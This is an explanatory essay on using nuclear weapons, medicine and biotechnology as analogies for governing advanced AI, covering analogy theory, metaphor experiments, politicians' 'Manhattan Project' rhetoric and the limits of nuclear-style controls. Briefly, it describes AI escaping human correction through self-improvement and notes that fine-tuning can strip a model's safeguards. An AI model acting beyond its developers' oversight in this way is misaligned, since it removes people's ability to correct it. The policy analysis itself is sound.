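# Nuclear weapons, medicine and biotechnology as comparisons for advanced AI

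## What does it mean to compare advanced AI with another technology?

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from an older technology. Some start from the atomic bomb and propose treaties, inspectors or deterrence. Others start from medicine, where a company must test a drug before selling it, or from biotechnology, where laboratories keep dangerous organisms behind sealed doors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the peace researcher Hatz (2025), observes that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals on catastrophic risk and international security. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, borrows from product safety law.

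### Advanced AI and the worries about it

Advanced AI means today's most capable general AI systems and the more capable ones people expect to follow. Policy papers often use the term "frontier AI" for models capable enough that they might seriously endanger the public, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

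A developer builds such a system by training it, a long computation that adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished model. Training and running the model take compute, which means specialised chips and computing time on them. Several of the control proposals that Hatz reviews target the chips because they are physical objects from a few suppliers, while weights are a file.

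The first worry is misuse. AI is dual-use, meaning people can use it for both peaceful and harmful ends. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) points out that a model that helps with drug design may also help someone create a new pathogen or automate a cyberattack. Once a developer releases a model's weights, others can easily copy and share them.

Conflict between states is a separate concern because it can arise without criminals misusing AI or a system malfunctioning. If AI brings a large strategic advantage, a government that fears falling behind has a reason to hurry and skimp on safety, and its rivals have a reason to stop it. Hatz finds scholars who worry that AI could upset the balance of power and raise the risk of war between great powers.

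Loss of control would mean that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer correct it. In one version, AI systems improve themselves in a feedback loop until they are too capable for people to oversee. Makrehchi treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences, and expects AI's ordinary effects to resemble those of earlier technologies.

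### What kind of technology is it?

Economists call technologies that change the whole economy, such as steam power and electricity, general-purpose technologies. The usual definition comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates its three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so gets cheaper for its users, and it makes it easier to invent and produce other things.

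Jovanovic and Rousseau add that most technologies have some of each quality, so the label marks a difference of degree. They measured two undisputed cases, electricity and computers, and found that electricity spread more evenly across American industry but computers improved far faster. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about 10 times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in the four decades after 1960.

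*AI and the Economy* (2026) judges that AI meets all three criteria for a general-purpose technology, because it has applications in nearly every sector, improves as computing power, algorithms and data grow, and supports new inventions in fields from medicine to transport. This judgement is qualitative and isn't based on measurements like those Jovanovic and Rousseau made. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) also finds a broad case for the label, but describes the evidence on how AI affects firms' performance as mixed.

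Nuclear weapons do not meet the first criterion, because businesses such as banks and bakeries have no use for them. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear comparison describe the weapons as a narrow class of military technology.

Medicine partly fits the definition of a general-purpose technology. It keeps improving, and its research feeds further research, but a drug treats particular conditions, and most businesses use no medicine to make what they sell. It looks more like one large sector with thousands of separate products, each with a stated use. Biotechnology comes closer. Drug makers, farmers and some manufacturers use its techniques, though that is still far from most of the economy. It does well on the third mark, which is leading to further inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite an early relative, hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches described as the invention of a method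 of inventing because breeders could use it to make a superior corn for each locality.

Nuclear weapons, medicine and biotechnology differ from one another as well as from AI. The first are weapons, the second is a sector of regulated products, and the third is a family of techniques. These differences affect how much a policy sacrifices. A state that gives up a weapon loses military power and not much else, whereas a cap on a general-purpose technology would affect nearly every industry. A measure that was justified for nuclear weapons could therefore sacrifice too much to be justified for AI, even if the dangers were equal.

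### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of analogy as reasoning from a familiar case, the source, to a new case, the target.

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

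The conclusion of an argument from analogy never follows with certainty. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they were inhabited.

Not every similarity strengthens an analogy, though Reid's list suggests otherwise. The encyclopedia entry borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but nobody would expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

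The psychologist Dedre Gentner built a theory of analogy on this selectiveness. In her account, people carry over connected systems of relations and drop isolated facts. Gentner (1983), *Structure-Mapping*, opens with the example that a battery is like a reservoir, because both store energy and release it to power something. Whether they have similar shapes does not affect the comparison. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, they carried over "more massive than" from the sun and planet to the nucleus and electron, because relative mass helps determine which body orbits which. They did not carry over "hotter than", because heat plays no part in the orbit.

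The philosopher Mary Hesse held that in a scientific argument by analogy, the similarities must be causally connected to the feature that the argument transfers, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target. Reid's argument does badly by this standard, since he had no account of how moons or rotation bring about life.

According to the encyclopedia entry, Hesse's condition is sound in spirit but too strict. It would rule out analogies in mathematics, which involve no causal relations, as well as Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning in 1749. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He knew that metal points attract the fluid and, without a causal theory, correctly suggested that they would attract lightning too.

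But Franklin's next sentence was "Let the experiment be made", and he could make it. Nobody can run a trial arms race or release a superintelligence to see what happens. When a test is that dangerous, arguments have to rely more on an account of causes, and Hesse's stricter standard is the safer one for arguments about AI. Applying it means asking what caused the outcome in the older case, whether the same cause is present in the new case, and whether anything there would prevent the same outcome. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, similarly says that an inference must not contradict what people already know about the new case.

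People do not naturally look past surface resemblance when they choose comparisons. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who gave participants a scenario and asked them for a persuasive analogy. Each scenario matched the underlying plot of a popular film that the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants drew on the film, compared with 30% when it did not. The first comparison that comes to mind may therefore do so because of surface resemblance. Gentner and Smith (2012) give the example of a dishwasher, which may look like a clothes dryer but works quite differently.

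### A worked example: electricity

Take electricity as the source and AI as the target, and try two conclusions.

If AI follows the pattern of electricity, its effect on productivity will show up late. American productivity growth fell as electrification arrived in the 1890s and picked up only after 1915. Jovanovic and Rousseau describe part of the reason. Textile mills at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts and drove the same looms. Productivity began to rise once machines with their own motors, and central power grids, had become widespread. Much of the gain came only after people rebuilt the factory around the new power source.

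That cause lies in how firms work, which has not changed in this respect. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) summarises the argument of the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that weak early figures are normal for a general-purpose technology because firms first have to redesign processes and reorganise work. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) gives much the same explanation for AI and is optimistic about the eventual gains. But today's figures would also be weak if the technology were never going to deliver. French evidence cited in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* is consistent with either explanation. It indicates that AI-using firms are more productive largely because productive firms adopt AI, except where firms develop it themselves. The comparison with electricity is therefore a reason to be patient with the statistics, but it cannot show that the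 gains are coming.

The other conclusion is that AI will take decades to reach most people, as electricity did. Jovanovic and Rousseau date electricity's arrival to 1894, when it supplied about one percent of the power in the median manufacturing industry. By 1929, 35 years later, nearly 70% of American households had a connection. The gap is 47 years if counted from Thomas Edison's first large power station, which opened in 1882. The causes of the delay were mostly physical. Wiring a house was expensive, rural homes were hard to reach, and affordable appliances were slow to appear.

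The inference fails here because AI reaches people over networks and devices they already have, so it needs no new wires to the home. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) contrasts earlier revolutions, which began in particular sectors and regions, with AI, which is entering virtually all industries at once.

However, a failed inference does not prove that the opposite conclusion is true. The personal computer needed no rural power lines either, and its price fell much faster than electricity's, yet Jovanovic and Rousseau found that American households adopted it at about the same pace as electricity. They suspect that the barrier was learning to use it. An AI system that accepts instructions in ordinary language probably lowers that barrier, but only data on AI adoption can show how much. The personal computer may also be a better comparison than electricity for judging how quickly people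 will adopt AI. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, cites a study by Bick, Blandin and Deming that compares the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet.

Both conclusions came from the same comparison, but only one held up. The question of whether AI is "like electricity" therefore has no useful answer until someone names the conclusion they want to draw.

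### Four uses of an analogy

People also use comparisons for different purposes. Prediction is the most demanding, and both electricity arguments were predictions. Someone who argues that what happened with an earlier technology will happen again with AI needs the same cause to be present in both cases.

A second use of comparison is to supply a template for policy. Courts routinely extend a rule from one case to another when the reason for the rule applies to both, as a line of British cases shows. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer maker liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The maker owed her reasonable care because she had no chance to inspect the drink before she received it. Judges later extended the duty to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They refused to extend it to protect a workman hurt by a defective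 crane. The crane was at least as dangerous as the ginger beer, but the reason for the duty didn't apply because he could examine the crane and knew about the defects.

A borrowed policy also needs the means of carrying it out to exist in the new setting. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A proposal for AI inspectors modelled on the agency depends on AI development leaving something for an inspector to find.

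Analogies can also serve as warnings, which only require that a similar failure be possible, even if nobody can say how likely it is. Hatz, who reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that even differences between the two fields can be instructive here, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. But warnings are easy to find, since every powerful technology has a disaster or a near miss in its past. A warning alone is therefore not enough to decide how much to spend on prevention.

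The least demanding use of a comparison is to widen the range of options that people will consider. In the 1940s serious people proposed placing atomic energy under international control, and Hatz observes that this history makes comparably ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss. The history is not evidence that such a plan would work. The discovery of the painkiller meperidine is a similar case from chemistry. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms when he saw one of them bend the tails of mice into an S, an effect previously observed only with morphine. He guessed from this resemblance that the compound might also relieve pain, but the evidence that it did came from tests on animals and then on people.

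A comparison causes trouble when people start treating it as a prediction rather than a suggestion, without checking it. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and spent years looking for the patterns of musical harmony in the light that atoms give off. Quantum theory later explained that light differently.

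## Do such comparisons change what people believe and decide?

Public figures have used the nuclear comparison to argue for a faster race, international inspectors and stricter regulation at home. This range suggests that a comparison doesn't settle what people decide, though it may still influence them. The better evidence on whether it does comes from psychology and the history of foreign policy.

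### Who makes the comparison

In November 2024, the first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security, and all 12 members voted for the report. It defined AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a priority rating. The program would largely pay private firms to go faster, unlike the wartime project, which was a secret programme under the army.

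Three months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers had enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) quotes him as saying "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project". The better-known wording, "Manhattan Project 2", comes from his news conference that day, which the local radio station WUOT covered in *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025). He concluded that the United States must produce far more electricity and that government should not obstruct industry. He also spoke of winning the "AI arms race". Within three weeks, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, he said he hated that phrase because he thought AI could advance drug discovery and science for all nations.

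In a November 2025 executive order, the White House (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, prefers to cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence projects would probably need "something like an IAEA" eventually. This body would cover efforts above some threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Brockman stood beside Wright at Oak Ridge in 2025. Altman again used the phrase "something like an IAEA" at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he stressed that such a body must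 be able to respond rapidly as circumstances change.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, uses different comparisons for different stages of the technology. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that the best analogy "at least at the current stage" is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He added that the most powerful systems might later, "perhaps relatively soon", look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". The Washington Examiner quotes that sentence to attack him in *Anthropic Armageddon*.

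In a Bloomberg interview the same month, according to a published summary of *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), Amodei also identified with the physicist Leo Szilard rather than with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Szilard's example could be used to argue either for caution or for trying to beat a rival. He urged other physicists to keep their work on fission secret, but he also wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb.

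Comparisons tend to lose their qualifications as people repeat them. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, starts from Amodei's sentence about nuclear materials and argues for controlling AI like nuclear technology. He first reports that Amodei thinks we may be approaching that point. A few paragraphs later, he describes AI without that qualification, as a technology that "its own chief executive calls comparably dangerous".

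The Romanian news site Digi24, in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article that argues the nuclear model is misleading. The *Foreign Affairs* article notes that Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons and that CIA director John Ratcliffe, like Altman, has pointed to the IAEA.

### What else people compare AI with

A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues that the nuclear analogy has won out over at least fifty others. The author supports this with examples rather than a count, so it is an informed impression. In *AI Is Like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what effects it has. His examples include a brain, the invention of fire, climate change and first contact with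 aliens.

Most of these comparisons do not compete with one another. Someone can think of AI as a brain when asking how it works and as fire when asking what it will do to society. Problems arise when a comparison made for one purpose leads people to favour a policy suited to another. For example, "Manhattan Project" describes a way of organising research and doesn't specify what to do with the result, but listeners who know the history may also think of AI as a weapon to use against an enemy.

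### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works to see how researchers, as opposed to politicians, use the nuclear case. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for pairs of terms such as "arms control" and "artificial intelligence", then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She included works that mainly concerned AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include the Cold War arms race. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

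She sorted them into four problem areas. One group of scholars studies the early years of nuclear technology, when physicists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. A second uses nuclear strategy to think about rivalry between states, and a third treats nuclear treaties and agencies as models for international institutions. The fourth studies safety regulation within a country, usually by comparison with nuclear power stations, and borrows practices such as accident reporting and rules on who pays after a disaster.

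Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. Her evidence includes warnings, but also scholars' use of nuclear theory without nuclear policy. She gives the example of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), whose model of technology races takes the tension between gaining power and risking catastrophe from nuclear rivalry, and the advantage of arriving first from patent races. In their model, which does not require AI to resemble a nuclear weapon, investment in safety can sometimes raise the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

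Hatz also found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology. They accept the phrase more readily for military uses of AI. Politicians don't generally make this distinction. Wright, for example, used the phrase while arguing for power stations.

Hatz's evidence that the nuclear comparison is useful comes from people who had already chosen to use it. Her sample would not include a scholar who found nuclear history unhelpful and wrote about banking regulation instead, and her exclusion rules also removed some general discussions of the analogy. Hatz shows convincingly that the comparison can help a careful author, but she does not measure its effect on readers, and calls it influential based on how often people use it. She also did not set out to test whether the proposals would work, or whether the same authors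 would have done better with medicine or aviation.

### Experiments with metaphors

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime rather than AI. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. Everyone saw the same statistics, but some read that crime was a "beast" ravaging the city and others that it was a "virus". When only that word differed, 71% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54% of the virus group. The others favoured social reforms.

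That difference, produced by one word, is larger than the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same research. When asked what had influenced them, most participants pointed to the crime figures and hardly any named the metaphor. The effect disappeared when it came at the end of the report, which suggests that the metaphor worked by changing how people read the facts that followed.

Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) then ran four experiments, published as *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They added a version of the text without any metaphor, which the original design had lacked, and in two of the experiments they asked for people's preferences both before and after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw.

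In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that public opinion about crime had moved since their first experiments, so the old answer options no longer separated people in the same way. They reported that the effect returned once they allowed for this. Their reply is reasonable, since a single word can't shift opinion much when nearly everyone already agrees, but it also means that the effect depends on the state of opinion and on how researchers measure it. The wider literature suggests that metaphor has a real but small effect. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard pooled earlier experiments in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002) and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between the use of metaphor and persuasion.

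A comparison with a historical event may influence people more than a metaphor does, because they know how the event ended. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested the effect of such comparisons in *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981). Students read about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy, and chose how the United States should respond. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, which hinted at the Second World War. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

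These details were irrelevant to the decision, but students who saw the Second World War hints recommended more forceful intervention than those who saw the Vietnam ones. Yet the two groups gave about the same ratings when asked how similar the crisis was to each war. The hints therefore seem to have affected their recommendations without changing their judgment of the similarity. Pointing out that a comparison is inexact may do little to weaken its influence, since Gilovich's students might well have agreed that theirs was inexact.

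Some research has tested metaphors for AI itself. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues described an AI assistant to 260 people using metaphors that implied more or less competence, then had them work with it. Unknown to the participants, a person played the assistant each time, without knowing which description the participant had seen. People rated the assistant better after a modest description, such as a toddler, than after an impressive one, probably because it exceeded their expectations.

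In *From Tools to Thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over a year. The metaphors people chose, and the warmth and competence these implied, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. This is a correlation, so it may be that distrust of AI leads people to call it a thief, rather than the other way around.

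None of these experiments tests the comparisons with nuclear weapons, medicine and biotechnology against one another, and none tests the phrase "AI arms race". Researchers could do so with a simple experiment in which they give four groups the same facts about an AI model, likening it to a bomb for one group, a new drug for another and an engineered virus for a third, with no comparison for the fourth, and then ask each group which policies it supports. Until someone does this, the experiments on crime and foreign crises suggest only that a comparison probably shifts opinion somewhat among people who have not made up their minds. On AI policy, that probably includes many voters, but it may not include a head of government with advisers and weeks to deliberate.

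### How leaders used history over Vietnam

The evidence about leaders is historical. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews with officials to study how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. They argued from several earlier events, including the Munich agreement of 1938 and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but Khong found that the Korean War was the most influential.

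In his account, an analogy helps a leader define the situation, judge the stakes and find a possible response. It also helps the leader assess whether that response would succeed, whether it would be right and what dangers it carries. The Korean analogy did all of this. It cast Vietnam as communist aggression from the north and implied that American intervention could succeed. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American forces advanced towards its border.

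The warning is the strongest part of Khong's case, because a general wish to stop communism would have fitted a much heavier bombing campaign just as well as the gradual one Johnson chose. Memories of China's intervention in Korea help to explain why he rejected the harsher options his military chiefs favoured. The analogy therefore helped Johnson choose among several ways to fight, and Khong can show this in more detail than he can show that it led the United States to war.

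The Korea analogy also survived informed criticism. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a long memorandum explaining why South Vietnam was different from Korea. In Korea, the United States had fought with a United Nations mandate and troops from many allies, for a reasonably stable government. It had none of these advantages in Vietnam. Ball lost the argument, although his objections were the right ones for judging the analogy because they concerned the causes of success in Korea.

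Sceptics reply that leaders decide first and look for a precedent afterwards, and there is evidence for this too. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (1995), Andrew Taylor and John Rourke studied the debate in Congress before the 1991 Gulf War, in which supporters of the war cited Munich and opponents cited Vietnam. They found that party and ideology explained the votes and, to a large extent, the choice of analogy.

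Khong replies that Johnson's advisers used the same analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. This only partly answers the objection, because officials in a closed meeting are still trying to persuade one another. The two findings may also be compatible. Members of Congress cast a yes-or-no vote, which party loyalty could decide, while Johnson's advisers had to work out a detailed plan and needed some idea of what each option would lead to.

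No comparable archive is open for decisions about AI, so it is hard to tell which pattern applies. Wright looks closer to the sceptics' account. He had founded and run an oil and gas company, and the policy he attached to "Manhattan Project 2" was more energy and fewer obstacles for industry, which he would presumably have favoured anyway. In his essay, Amodei also gives his conclusion, that the risks have arrived and AI needs binding regulation, before he turns to cars, airplanes and drugs. If the comparison affects his readers, it probably affects what kind of regulation they imagine.

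## In what ways is AI like nuclear weapons, and in what ways not?

In *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI, and conclude that the differences matter more. The equal counts don't contradict this, because a difference matters only if someone's conclusion depends on it, and the same difference can undermine one proposal without affecting another. Nine features are relevant to the nuclear policies that people most often borrow for AI.

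| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of possible harm | Millions of deaths within hours; physicists can calculate the effects of a blast | Possibly as large, but nobody can calculate it |
| Strategic value | Very high, but extra warheads add little once a state can destroy its rival | Possibly very high, with no obvious point at which it levels off |
| Dual use | Power stations share materials and equipment with bomb-making, but a bomb takes further steps | The same model can do the peaceful and the harmful task |
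| Physical traceability | Uranium and plutonium are hard to make and fairly easy to track | Chips are physical, but a finished model is a file |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Range of uses | Deterring and fighting wars | Nearly every industry |
| Visibility of the harm | Two destroyed cities | No mass deaths so far |
| Speed of change | Fast at first, slow for decades since | Fast, with frequent new models |
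| Acting on its own | A warhead does nothing until someone uses it | AI agents can pursue a task without step-by-step instructions |

### The case for the comparison

AI and nuclear weapons are most alike in what could go wrong. Makrehchi sees the resemblance in their consequences rather than their physics, since both could fail irreversibly. They differ in how well people can predict the damage. A physicist can work out what a warhead of a given size would do to a city, but nobody can do the same for advanced AI, because the damage would depend on what future systems can do, who uses them and how well others have prepared.

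This uncertainty undermines rankings such as Elon Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a more modest statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The uncertainty does not undermine that statement, because a government can take precautions without knowing which danger is greatest.

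Comparing AI to nuclear weapons also conveys that governments might plan to sabotage a rival's AI project. Comparisons with electricity and the printing press do not, since governments did not plan to sabotage a rival's power stations for fear that it would electrify first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws on nuclear strategy to describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which any state's bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage by its rivals. In *Foreign Policy*, Chakravorti (2026) also recommends nuclear weapons over electrification as the parallel. He sees similar systemic risks, a similar need for coordination, and early years with the same brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

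Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear weapons and AI both give great powers an edge, but that AI's advantages do not plateau. Once a country has enough protected warheads to destroy its enemy, more of them add little, whereas better AI might keep bringing gains in intelligence work, cyberattack and weapons design. If so, there is little reason to expect an AI race to settle down once both sides reach a certain level. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads long after they had enough. Either way, governments have good reason to treat AI as a matter of national security.

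Governments may have trouble telling who is ahead in AI. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but an AI breakthrough inside a company gives off no such signal. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. Its examples of misjudgement are the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and, more recently, the cheap but capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. This difference weakens any plan that relies on a rival noticing in time, though it gives governments no reason to fear one another less.

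### Why AI is harder to lock down

Klyman and Piliero begin their case against locking down AI by noting that nuclear weapons and AI both need a scarce physical input, which is enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for an AI model. Few actors have enough computing power to build the most advanced models, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply.

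AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons once somebody has the finished product. A country that helps another to build a bomb has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists across borders, and intelligence agencies watch for this. Released model weights can spread without any such shipment, and users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards with further training. The AI industry is also broad. In 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. They conclude that governments cannot contain the technology itself and should therefore concentrate on norms of behaviour and on risk assessments before release.

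The figure of 51 counts the firms that can build a notable model. Far fewer can build the most advanced one, by the article's own account of computing power. The argument therefore weakens the case for trying to keep an ability from others permanently, but not the case for controlling who gets it first, which the article itself suggests doing through chips. How long such a lead would last depends on how quickly others catch up. In 2024, many models just one generation behind the leaders were free to download.

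Peaceful and harmful uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but no comparable measurement separates an AI model's peaceful abilities from its harmful ones. Klyman and Piliero describe a hard line between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a power station can run without either of the two processes that yield bomb material, enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing spent fuel for plutonium. They overstate the case in saying that these processes have no peaceful purpose. France reprocesses fuel from its power stations, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can go on to enrich it for a bomb.

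Under a nuclear bargain, a country receives reactor fuel and gives up the means of making bombs. This is hard to copy for AI because nobody can share a general model's peaceful uses without also sharing its dangerous ones. Countries could still make agreements about particular uses. *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Townhall, 2026), by a former nuclear command officer, proposes that states agree never to let AI authorise a strategic attack on its own. Such a ban makes sense whatever else the same model can do, although checking compliance would be difficult.

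AI's range of uses makes any broad restriction more harmful, as the example of banks and bakeries suggested. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This is a good argument against rationing AI in general, but a much weaker one against strict rules for the few models that could help someone start a pandemic, because a hospital that reads scans with AI does not need those models. Makrehchi would likewise govern most uses with ordinary standards and audits, and keep capability thresholds, staged release and international coordination for the extreme ones.

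Private ownership of AI is the difference that troubles Daalder most. The United States does not let companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons, so he sees a double standard in leaving a comparably dangerous technology almost unregulated. Companies did help make the first bombs. DuPont, for example, built the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State under a government contract, but the government owned the plutonium and decided how to use it.

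Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models belong to companies, which make their own decisions about them. This difference undermines proposals that rely only on diplomacy, but it doesn't show that governments must leave the companies alone. A treaty would accomplish little unless each government could first control its own companies. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

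### Who decides to launch, and who decides to release

In a September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons compares the American president with the heads of the leading AI companies. The president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and an aide carries the equipment for giving the order wherever the president goes. Executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei likewise make individual decisions to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. They would cause harm less directly, because other people would have to misuse the models first.

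Gibbons uses the comparison to warn against leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with the president having sole authority, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. Amodei's June essay called for government intervention to stop the deployment of risky models, and she reads it as an argument against sole authority in AI.

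In her view, the analogy fails because AI executives face weaker checks than a US president does. Voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, the 25th Amendment allows for their removal, and the military can refuse an order that breaks the laws of armed conflict. AI executives have no democratic mandate. They answer to investors and shareholders, and seem to face few consequences when they stray from their companies' public-spirited mission statements. OpenAI's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

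Timing makes the contrast less one-sided than Gibbons suggests. A president who believes that missiles are on their way has minutes to respond, which is too little time for impeachment or the 25th Amendment to matter. An AI company prepares a release over weeks or months, so a regulator would have time to review it. The usual defence of sole authority, that a leader under attack has no time to consult, therefore does not justify letting one executive decide on a release. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it later, provided it hasn't published the weights.

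### Surety and the business of selling AI

Gibbons's second comparison is with "surety", the word the Department of Defense's Nuclear Matters Handbook uses for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. The aim is to keep weapons out of the wrong hands and prevent inadvertent launches. Soldiers guard the weapons, and technical systems such as the permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon, block unauthorised use. Klyman and Piliero report that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants to find an equivalent for AI. Each side would want its rival to use such a lock too.

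AI companies, by contrast, depend on rapid and widespread distribution. A nuclear arsenal serves its main purpose in storage, by deterring enemies who know about it, whereas a model in storage earns nothing. Developers have to pay for chips and satisfy investors, and their revenue grows with the number of customers and the number of tasks those customers can give the model. Strict custody would cost a developer much of that revenue, and a less careful competitor would probably gain its customers. A company also cannot vet the general public as an air force vets the small number of people who handle warheads.

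Some parts of surety are compatible with this business. A company can lock up the weights, since customers who send their questions to a data centre never need a copy, and it can test a new model in a sealed environment. Positive control is much harder, because millions of customers decide what to ask and the company's filters have to distinguish a chemist from a poisoner by what each of them types. The contrast with warheads illustrates Hatz's point that differences can teach, since it shows that securing the weights better would not stop customers from misusing the model.

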